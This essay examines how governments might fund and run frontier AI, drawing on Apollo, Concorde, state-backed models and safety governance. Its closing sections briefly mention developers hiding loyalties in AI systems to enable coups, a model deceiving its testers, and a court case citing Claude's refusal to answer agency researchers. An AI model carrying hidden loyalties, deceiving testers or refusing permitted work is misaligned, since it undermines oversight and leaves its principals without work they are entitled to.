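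Part of the decline was normal for an engineering project. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* explains that costs peak during development and fall once the work shifts to production and flights. But political support was also fading. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings to save money, although it already had the rockets for them. In its 1973 budget proposal, the agency stated that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and needed no more funding.

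NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, has cost about $6 billion a year since 2017, a seventh of Apollo's peak annual cost. Dreier projects that Artemis will have spent roughly $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028, while Apollo had spent about $290 billion by its first landing. The United States still wants to go to the Moon, but it has been willing to go more slowly because it is not in a race.

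### Concorde and the cost of leaving

The British Cabinet knew in 1962 that a supersonic airliner made little commercial sense. A committee under the deputy prime minister, Rab Butler, found that the project could not be justified on normal economic grounds. Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, worried that neither the manufacturers nor the state airline, BOAC, would put in their own money. In *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), the Cabinet official Peter Baldwin recalls that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by saying, "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone".

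The commitment grew while officials were drafting the agreement with France. In July 1962 it covered only feasibility studies, for which the Treasury allowed £50,000. By early November it had become an agreement to design an aircraft, and by the end of that month a treaty to design and produce one. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven articles, which divide the work, expense and proceeds equally between the two countries, but it has no provision for withdrawal. Peter Thorneycroft, who negotiated much of the deal, told Christopher Benjamin, an official in his office, that one could not begin something so large with the French by assuming it would stop.

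A Labour government took office in October 1964 and announced within days that it wanted to re-examine Concorde, which ministers meant to cancel. The government's lawyers warned that France could sue at the International Court of Justice in The Hague, would win, and might receive damages of about £200 million. That figure was the lawyers' estimate of what a court would award France for its losses. The treaty itself set no payment for termination, as Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1964).

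In 1962 the Cabinet expected Concorde to cost £150 million to £170 million, of which Britain would pay half, or at most £85 million. Estimates had risen by the time the government considered withdrawing, but the expected penalty for doing so was still more than twice Britain's original share. In January 1965 the government gave up trying to withdraw.

Sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered, played almost no part in this. Britain had spent less than £12 million on Concorde in 1963 and 1964 together, according to figures in Hansard (1973). The damages were a future cost, so it was reasonable to consider them.

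The fate of other aircraft suggests that the treaty mattered. Within a few months the same government cancelled three British military planes that were not covered by a treaty, including the TSR2 bomber, which was much further along in development than Concorde. However, Jenkins also thought that cancelling all four projects within six months would have damaged the aircraft industry too much, so the other cancellations may have helped to save Concorde.

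France's threat to go to court may have been a bluff. Jenkins later heard strong hints, which he could not fully verify, that France would have let Concorde be cancelled if Britain had held out a little longer. Handel Davies, a British official who knew his French counterparts well, was sure that they would have carried out the threat. Either way, the treaty kept Britain in the project because British ministers believed the threat.

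By 1974 it had become easier for Britain and France to leave the Concorde project. They had agreed in 1968 on what would count as a fundamental change of circumstances, and a joint committee now concluded that one had occurred because the market had virtually disappeared. Pan American and TWA had given up their delivery positions the year before. Yet in July 1974 the two governments agreed to finish the 16 aircraft already under way, but to build no more.

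By then, concern about jobs was protecting the project. Tony Benn, the industry minister, represented Bristol, where much of the British work took place. He recalled in FlightGlobal that he had fought cancellation by telling the Cabinet that a quarter of a million jobs were at stake. That was an advocate's figure, but the argument did not depend on selling any aircraft.

By 1971 the public debate over Concorde included sunk costs. *The Concorde* (The Spectator, 1971) argued that past spending should be ignored and only future spending should count. The principle is correct, but it did not justify building the aircraft. By the end of 1976 production had cost the British government £289 million and brought in £119 million, according to Hansard (1977). Even excluding all development spending, the government had recovered about 41 pence of each pound it spent on production.

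Concorde's total cost to Britain and France rose from the original £170 million to over £1.7 billion, partly because of inflation. British taxpayers paid about £880 million, and the two national airlines received 14 of the aircraft practically free. But Britain's bill never exceeded about 0.1 percent of GDP a year, so the government could afford to continue a bad project for a long time.

### The American airliner

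Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963. It was to be larger and faster than Concorde, and the government would pay most of the development cost. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969. Two years later, Boeing was still building the American prototypes.

President Richard Nixon's administration had asked for $290 million for the supersonic transport (SST), according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*. Supporters in Congress cited the balance of payments and technological leadership, while opponents objected to the noise, pollution and expense. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted to end the funding, by 218 to 204 according to the Crimson and 215 to 204 according to American Heritage, a history magazine. Nixon lobbied undecided senators in person until the Senate vote began, according to the Crimson's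 *Senate Defeats SST*, but six days after the House vote the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money.

Supporters tried to revive the airliner in May. They pointed out that the project had already cost $1 billion and that 26 airlines still had orders for 122 aircraft, according to HistoryNet. This time the Senate rejected the attempt by 58 to 37 (The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971)).

Congress abandoned an airliner after spending $1 billion on it, whereas Britain had kept one after spending less than £12 million. In these two cases, the rules for cancelling mattered more than the embarrassment of writing off sunk costs. Congress had to approve new money for the American plane, so a simple majority could end it. Britain had to get France's consent to withdraw from its project or risk a lawsuit.

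American Heritage suggests that the airliner might have survived if more money had already been spent on it and more jobs had depended on it. That is possible, because the first votes, in March, were close. If six representatives and three senators had changed sides, the programme would have kept its funding, but only until the financial year ended in June, when Congress would have had to vote on new money.

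The United States lost very little by dropping out of the race to build a supersonic airliner. Senator Barry Goldwater wrongly predicted that the country would lose its world lead in building airframes within ten years. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. A majority in Congress had doubted that the winner would gain much, and if so, a rival's lead was no reason to keep spending.

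### Does size explain which programmes last?

These histories suggest that states keep modest programmes alive for decades but maintain very large budgets for only a few years, unless there is a war, a treaty or a strong constituency of voters and companies that would lose from cancellation.

The part about large budgets fits the table. Only the Manhattan Project and Apollo reached 0.4 percent of GDP, and neither stayed near that level for much more than five years. The war removed the usual limits on the Manhattan Project's spending, though it did not make the project last longer, because the bomb was finished in 1945. The army first expected to spend about $148 million and eventually spent $2.2 billion. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the project.

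The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb factories from the Manhattan Project, is an exception to the rule. For most of the 1950s it cost roughly as large a share of GDP as the project had at its peak. A government can therefore sustain spending of this size for a decade if its armed forces want ever more of the product and a hostile power is building the same thing. Frontier AI might come to resemble nuclear weapons in this respect, but so far the Pentagon has spent only a tiny fraction of such sums on access to models.

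The claim about modest programmes is weaker, because both programmes that Congress cancelled were cheap. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator with an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, cost about 0.01% of GDP in its most expensive years. The Reagan administration had promoted it as a way to restore American leadership, and in 1989 the House backed its construction by 331 votes to 92. The expected price then rose from $5.9 billion to about $11 billion, the Cold War ended and foreign partners contributed little. Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion, and provided another $640 million to close it down (AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993)).

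The International Space Station survived that same year, although it cost much more and the House had come within one vote of cancelling it in June. *Looking Back* (1993), written for the American Institute of Physics days after the collider's end, attributes the difference partly to the station supporting far more jobs in many more places. A larger budget can therefore win a programme more political support, and a small programme can have too little to survive.

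Europe's rival machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, also ran over budget, from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs, but it was completed, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) gives much of the credit to the governing council of CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider. The council represents ministries of the member states and usually decides by consensus, so the project did not face a yearly vote on whether to continue. But CERN also had experienced managers and could reuse an existing tunnel, while the Americans had to build a new laboratory. Riordan thinks a smaller American collider at an existing site would probably have survived too.

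ITER also has a treaty, which barred members from withdrawing in the first ten years and requires any that leave later to pay their share of the construction cost. The United States left the project during its design phase in the late 1990s, before the treaty existed. It later returned and has stayed, but in 2008 Congress withheld almost all of that year's payment. The members have also faced long delays. They first hoped to start the reactor in 2016, and a 2024 plan puts the start of research at 2034.

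The Strategic Defense Initiative never produced the shield Reagan described in 1983. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Pentagon continued the work under new names to counter North Korean and Iranian missiles, and it has recently spent around $10 billion a year on missile defence. The programme had contractors in many states and a military customer that could redefine the threat, though no treaty protected it.

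The American government also persisted with energy research, but with less success. It spent $118 billion, in 2008 dollars, over the 35 years after the 1973 oil crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is more than Apollo cost, but the annual budget was near its peak only from 1975 to 1980. President Jimmy Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war". When oil prices fell in the 1980s, Congress cut funding for most of the programmes but did not end them.

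A low cost makes it easier for a state to continue a programme, but ending the modest programmes that lasted would also have hurt powerful interests, such as a partner government, the armed forces or legislators from many districts. Very large budgets need an enemy as well, and usually end when the state reaches its goal or no longer fears that enemy. Seven hand-picked programmes cannot prove this, and the evidence on very large budgets comes from only two of them and the nuclear build-up that followed.

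### How frontier AI differs

Apollo's engineers spent heavily to solve a set of problems once, and each flight then used the same rocket and spacecraft designs. In AI, each generation of models costs several times as much as the last. If the United States carried out one training run a year, starting at $4 billion, and each cost 2.5 times as much as the one before, the fifth would cost $156 billion. That is more than the roughly $130 billion that Apollo's peak share of GDP would equal today.

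Spending on such a programme would never level off as Apollo's did. For the first few years, it would be too small to attract much attention in Congress. It would then grow from Concorde's share of the economy to Apollo's in about a year and a half, with no guarantee that costs would fall after that.

Expensive programmes usually continue for decades on smaller budgets. Artemis, for example, can still reach the Moon on a seventh of Apollo's yearly funding, only later. An AI laboratory with a fixed budget, however, could increase its training compute only as hardware became cheaper, by roughly fivefold in five years, compared with more than a thousandfold at the historical rate.

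AGI is also harder to define as a goal. The Congressional Research Service argues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo benefited from having a single concrete goal, while energy research had several that sometimes conflicted. Everyone could see whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had walked on the Moon, but people disagree about what AGI is. A government could therefore declare victory early to save money, and supporters could always claim that the next run would be the decisive one. However, each new AI model can show the public some progress, which is a political advantage over Apollo, whose first landing took eight years.

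Private companies have paid for frontier AI so far, whereas the government paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing from the beginning. British companies refused to risk their own money on Concorde, but ministers ignored this warning. A government that took over AI training after a crash would be funding something that investors had backed and then abandoned. It would inherit chips, data centres and trained staff, whereas Apollo had to create its equipment and workforce. But it would have to explain to voters why it knew better than the investors.

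The companies' political support would come largely from shareholders, lenders and chip makers, since data centres employ few people once they are built. These groups have influence, but they mainly want their money back, and the government could repay them without funding another training run.

A treaty would be the strongest protection against a change of government. Belfield and Abecassis and colleagues propose shared laboratories, which could make withdrawal expensive, as ITER does. But a treaty protects only what its members have agreed to build. In the 1960s the aircraft industry generally expected a faster and larger airliner to succeed Concorde. The treaty kept the Concorde project going until the aircraft entered service, but nobody built the successor. AI scaling would need a larger training run every year or two, so the members would have to agree each time to pay several times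 more than before.

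## How much frontier progress state money buys

A state that keeps paying for training runs may still get less for its money than a private laboratory would. A simple product describes how a budget turns into progress:

progress = *M* × *k* × *u* × *q*

*M* is the money for computing hardware, *k* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *u* is the share of that power that does useful work during a run. The last factor, *q*, is the quality of a team's methods relative to the leading laboratory's, so a team with *q* = 0.5 needs twice as much compute as that laboratory for the same result.

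Suppose a private laboratory and a state programme each buy $10 billion of hardware, as in the earlier worked example, and train for 100 days. The state programme does somewhat worse on everything except money:

| | Private laboratory | State programme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for hardware | $10 billion | $10 billion | 1 |
| Peak FLOP per second per dollar | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.75 |
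| Useful share of peak | 40% | 28% | 0.7 |
| Quality of methods | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result, in the leader's FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.26 |

The state gets about a quarter of the private result and would have to spend $38 billion to match it. If politicians also split the hardware between two regions that cannot train one model together, the state's largest run would be about an eighth the size of the private one.

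For illustration, a state that loses 10 percent on each of the three factors keeps 73 percent of the result, while one that loses half on each keeps an eighth. At the recent growth rate of training compute, a programme that keeps a quarter of the result would be roughly a year behind.

### Procurement, shared machines and clearances

Slow purchasing lowers *k*, because chips keep improving while officials compare bids. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, as Berg and Ho assume, a state that fixes its order a year before delivery gets 23 percent less computing per dollar than a buyer of the newest chips.

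Large public purchases can take years. In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed the replacement contracts in December 2022. By comparison, xAI built the first Colossus cluster in just over four months.

Governments can skip competitive bidding in an emergency, but they can lose a lot of money by buying in haste. Britain bought protective equipment this way in 2020 and later wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12 billion it had spent in the first year of the pandemic.

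Public computing centres also have to serve many users. The H100 section of France's Jean Zay supercomputer has 1,456 Nvidia chips and offers scientists up to 12.75 million chip-hours a year, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model on the Jean Zay Supercomputer* (2026). At 40 percent of peak speed, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if France gave one model the whole year's capacity, the training run would be slightly smaller than the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Lucie, a small French language model, received about 5 percent of a year's capacity.

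Sharing a machine also lowers *u*. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes training the Swiss model Apertus on a national supercomputer that also serves other sciences. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, and training speed varied from run to run. A software fault fixed in 2022 still crashed the machine because the centre had not yet validated a newer operating system kernel. The engineers solved most of these problems and reached about 723 tokens per second on each chip. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 31 percent of the chip's peak speed, compared with the 40 percent that Berg and Ho assume.

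Staffing would also slow a secret project. An American top-secret clearance took around eight months in 2024 and 2025, and applicants normally have to be citizens. In 2022 only about 37 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some of the others have since become citizens, but the usual rules would still exclude much of the field. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the department exempted them for one of the models two weeks later.

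### Pay, know-how and users

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. On that estimate, a team whose methods are eight months old has a *q* of 0.5, and a team whose methods are sixteen months old has a *q* of 0.25.

Low pay is therefore a false economy. Research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion on staff and $6 billion on chips. Halving pay would free $2 billion, enough to buy a third more chips. But if the staff it could still hire fell a little over three months further behind in their methods, the extra chips would only offset the loss.

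Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant compute and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly doubt that money alone can buy the know-how that frontier laboratories have built up.

A government can avoid civil-service pay scales by having a contractor employ the staff, as the United States does at its Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal would rather the government hire AI experts directly. They argue that consulting firms have charged high rates for work of uneven quality, and that staff with a sense of mission would cost less. This is a good argument for employing people who can judge what companies sell to the state, but it is less convincing for a frontier laboratory, because the gap between public and private pay is widest there.

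Without a popular product, a state laboratory also learns less from its users. Companies see where millions of people find a model wrong or unhelpful, and use that feedback in the later stages of training. For Apertus, volunteers labelled a sample of the data for one of these stages, and a classifier based on the Chinese model Qwen labelled the rest. A government could instead ask its own employees to test a model, and their feedback might be better than the public's for cyber defence or intelligence work.

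### What a state can do better

The state's largest advantage is that it can pool computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute. With that much, a state project that keeps 26 percent of a private laboratory's efficiency, as in the example, would achieve 1.05 to 1.3 times the result of the largest private project, so pooling would roughly cancel the efficiency losses.

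However, a state gains only once from pooling its companies' chips, while a gap in methods can keep growing. Most countries have too few chips for pooling to make much difference. In a boom, the government would also have to take the chips away from paying customers.

A single project could also pool secrets that rival laboratories now keep from each other. Suppose each of four laboratories has found a different way to reduce the compute it needs by 20 percent. A project that combined all four methods would need 59 percent less, and would get almost twice as much from its chips as a laboratory with only one of them. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers already take ideas with them when they change employers.

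Secrecy can hinder this sharing. In the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required, while J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, insisted on open discussion inside the laboratory. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that the government has decades of experience protecting weapons and state secrets. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

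States can direct electricity to a chosen site and wait longer for results. A public laboratory with no customers expecting a new model could double its training compute by running for 200 days instead of 100, though its methods would be older by the end. Patience is more useful for research with no early payoff, such as the work that led to the internet.

Japan's Fifth Generation project shows how patient state funding can go wrong. Between 1982 and 1992, the trade ministry spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) trying to build a computer that reasoned by formal logic, with many processors working in parallel. The researchers built working machines with hundreds of processors, but ordinary workstations improved so fast that few customers wanted special hardware. Meanwhile, AI research was moving towards statistics and neural networks. The ministry kept its promise to fund the project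 for ten years, and by the end most of the field had abandoned the project's method.

### The record of state-backed models

Three publicly supported language models can be compared with the largest models of their time. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25 percent. The costs are rough estimates and cover only the final training run.

| Model and release | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of computing | MMLU | Leading model then | Share of its compute |
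|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | About €3 million | 39% | Google's PaLM, 69% | 16% |
| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | $10–20 million | 71% | GPT-4, 87% | 18% |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | $12–18 million | 65–70% | Grok 3 (largest known), around 90% | 2% |

Small budgets explain much of the gap. None of these runs cost much more than $20 million, which OpenAI burns in about four hours at its expected rate for 2026. Between Falcon and Apertus, the compute used in frontier runs grew almost twentyfold while the compute used in the public run less than doubled, so the public run fell from about a sixth of frontier compute to a sixtieth.

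Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. On budgets like these, states have built models that were further behind. Apertus scored about the same on MMLU as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost three years before Apertus came out.

The company Hugging Face coordinated about a thousand volunteer researchers to build BLOOM. The French state's main contribution was time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, as *BLOOM* (2022) acknowledges. The model used slightly more compute than GPT-3 and came out two years later, yet it scored about five points lower on MMLU, partly because its developers trained it on 46 human languages and MMLU is in English.

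Falcon is better evidence of what a state-run laboratory can do. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, trained it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon, which avoided the problems of a shared public machine. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues report in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) that Falcon's average score on a set of language tasks was 99.5 percent of that of Google's PaLM 2 Large, which had supposedly used about twice the compute. Falcon did clearly worse on two of the tasks, but its methods were evidently close to Google's. GPT-4 was well ahead, and Almazrouei and colleagues attribute most of that difference to its larger training run.

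Abu Dhabi did not follow this success with a larger run. By 2025 the institute's new models had at most 34 billion parameters, compared with Falcon's 180 billion. Meanwhile, the emirate's fund MGX was buying shares in American laboratories. The rulers could have afforded a bigger Falcon but evidently preferred these investments.

Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre built Apertus with aims other than producing the most capable model. *Apertus* (2025) credits a grant from the centre, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's purpose as serving the public interest and strengthening the country's digital sovereignty. The developers published the training data and code and tried to respect the wishes of website owners who did not want their text used. These choices can lower test scores, so Apertus's scores are weak evidence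 of what the same engineers could do with a frontier budget.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory supported by the science ministry and the city, briefly seemed to have the world's largest AI model. Its WuDao 2.0, released in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. But the model used only a small part of them for each word, so it was less capable than its size suggested, and there is no reliable figure for its compute or cost. The project's more lasting contribution was to bring together people who also built companies. Tang Jie, who led it, helped to found Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later founded Moonshot AI. China's strongest models now come from companies like these.

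Saudi Arabia has tried both building a model and ordering one. In 2025 Saudi Gazette described ALLaM 34B, from the state-owned company HUMAIN, as the work of Saudi talent. In September 2026 HUMAIN announced humain-m3, which, according to GDN Online, it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax started from its own M3 model and trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text.

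*Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* (Dou) reports HUMAIN's claim that humain-m3 averaged 89.37 percent on seven Arabic tests and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a tenth of the model's 428 billion parameters are active for each token, the Arabic training took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than BLOOM's training run four years earlier. A state can therefore buy a very good model for its own language at a modest price if someone else has already paid for the expensive training of the base model.

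### A state laboratory or a subsidised company

Weak results from public laboratories do not show that companies waste public money. According to Lu and colleagues, a government can build a model in a ministry, pay a public research institute to build it, or use a company that it owns or can influence. Falcon and Apertus came from public institutes. DeepSeek has state investors but is a private company with its own founder, staff and methods.

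In the example, a state that gives its $10 billion to the private laboratory gets the full 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost four times as much as it would get from its own programme. But it gives up some control and the chance to pool rivals' chips. Conditions on the money can also reduce how much computing it buys. If the money may buy only domestic chips that deliver half as much computing per dollar, as could happen in China, the state loses half of the advantage.

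The company must still be in good condition when the state steps in. If price competition has ruined its investors, it still has users and their feedback, but if customers found little value in its models, many will have left. Years of guaranteed funding could also weaken the habits that made the company efficient, because it would no longer lose money by falling behind.

Sitaraman and Pascal answer the charge that governments cannot build or hire fast enough by saying that public AI would exist alongside private AI. It could then concentrate on safety and national security, where companies invest too little. That defence is reasonable while the companies are healthy, but after a collapse the public laboratory might have to do frontier research alone. A programme that got only a quarter as much from its money as the companies did would still produce better models than no programme.

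### Would the researchers stay after a takeover?

If a government took over a working laboratory, it would acquire the chips and models, but the researchers could resign. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and the board soon reinstated him.

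A government that took over a laboratory during a boom would also risk losing its staff. It would have to buy the employees' shares, which would make many employees rich enough to stop working or start a company. After a crash, the shares would be worth little and few other laboratories would be hiring, so more employees would probably stay, though some would still find private work. Three of Falcon's authors, Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, left in 2023 to found the start-up Adaptive ML.

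Some researchers would object to working for a government, especially on weapons, but those who protest do not always resign. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Only about a dozen reportedly resigned over it, though Google did not renew the contract.

The state could afford to keep the most important researchers. Paying 1,000 of them $5 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, or 11 percent of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026. The difficulty is political, since each would earn more than twelve times the US president's salary.

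Patriotism can make up for some of the difference in pay for a while. Many scientists went to Los Alamos because they feared a German bomb, but Oppenheimer and many of his colleagues left within months of the end of the war. A state laboratory that needs a better model every year would have to keep its researchers long after the emergency they joined for had ended.

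## What changes for safety when states and believers pay

Whoever pays for a laboratory can influence how carefully it works. Private investors want models that sell and that don't lead to expensive lawsuits. A government, or a founder who wants AGI for reasons other than profit, can disregard both concerns, which could make a project either more careful than it would be under private investors or much less careful.

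### Customers, insurers and shareholders

A company that releases a dangerous model may lose customers, face lawsuits and pay more for insurance, so its shareholders have a reason to want caution. A founder with a majority of the votes can overrule the other shareholders, but customers and courts can still punish the company.

A state programme avoids most of this pressure. Governments usually bear their own losses instead of buying insurance, and citizens can sue them only where the law allows it. A 1988 US Supreme Court decision also protects their contractors. A company that builds military equipment to precise government specifications is generally not liable for a faulty design if it warned officials of the dangers it knew about. A laboratory that trained a model to such specifications might claim the same protection. It would then have less reason to avoid dangers, though it would still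 have a reason to report them to officials.

Investors and customers also push laboratories to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it. A state laboratory with nothing to sell could spend longer on testing.

The American nuclear programme shows that state funding can go with either weak or strong attention to safety. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium works deliberately released radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production, and people living nearby did not learn of it until 1986. The US Navy says it has run nuclear ships since 1955 without a reactor accident. Neither programme had customers, but the Navy had other reasons to avoid accidents, because its sailors lived beside the reactors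 and its ships needed permission to enter foreign ports. Hanford's managers were under pressure to produce plutonium, and secrecy protected them from complaints.

### Secrecy and outside testing

Secrecy is useful because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, and a laboratory that pauses gains little safety if a rival continues with a copy. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models. According to Belfield, in 2024 no company reached the third level, at which a laboratory can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Protection against a hostile state requires the fourth or fifth, and companies would probably need help from their countries' intelligence agencies to reach those levels.

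A classified project would shut out most of the researchers who now test models and publish what they find. The government could give some of them security clearances, but clearances take months, and cleared researchers could not warn the public about what they found.

Staff inside the project would then be the main source of warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a formal process for staff to dispute technical decisions anonymously through a representative.

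Existing law may not protect people who use such channels. It covers government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers may be unable to prove that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

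Courts provide some oversight, but slowly. In November 2026 a federal judge described a Pentagon panel on future warfare as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Three watchdog groups had to sue before the judge ordered the panel to preserve its records. The panel only gives advice, and outsiders would probably have even more trouble getting records from a secret training project.

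### Fewer racers, more power in one place

If a country merges its laboratories, they no longer have to race one another. This could reduce the risk of a disaster, because additional teams can make one more likely in a racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). But greater hostility between teams also increases the danger in that model, so two rival governments might take more risks than several companies in one country.

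Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise development, but argues that the main advantage of a single project is that it can set one list of danger signs that stop training. No domestic competitor could gain by ignoring them.

The main objection is that a single project gives a few people control of the most capable AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems that can do these people's work would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen:

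- A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only one leader.
- Developers could hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that the army or other institutions later adopt.
- A small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or influence the public.

Proposed safeguards against AI-assisted coups include training models to refuse to help, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best ones. A national project makes shared access harder, because part of its purpose is to keep its models from rivals.

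Private development has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a founder with voting control could keep the best models for himself. Defenders of a national project can answer that a president faces courts, elections and Congress, but those checks work only if the project is answerable to them. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to block a training run.

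### Who can order a pause?

A single payer can stop a training run that competing companies would all continue. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any member of the technical staff could halt a run immediately through a designated colleague, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could order a halt at any time. A supermajority of the board would have to approve before the project started training, moved to the later stages, used the model internally or gave it access to more systems.

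At each of these points, the engineers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designers to show that the expected frequency of a large core meltdown is less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make such a case for AI models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. She also worries that fear of foreign rivals would tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when the tests are inconclusive.

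Events in 2026 suggest how a government might use this power. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman and Musk agreed, and more than 1,000 laboratory staff also called for pacing. President Trump refused, citing competition with China. If the federal government had been the only funder, the president could have forbidden a pause even if the people building the models had asked for one.

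This evidence is limited because a chief executive risks little by calling for everyone to slow down, and Anthropic is the only one of these companies known to have moved the start of a training run. Trump might also judge the risks differently if his own government were responsible for the models. His administration has been willing to restrict AI in other ways, and in June it limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, but so far it has cared more about who uses advanced models than about how fast companies build them.

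### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A payer may also want to decide what a model refuses to do. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers, but they still could not use Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, according to a summary of the later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

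In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the Pentagon ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions about the two laws:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
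| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September |

The definitions come from Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

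The majority in Washington decided that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its opinions, had led to the designation under the second law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge held that this law, too, required malicious intent.

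That is the latest ruling, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

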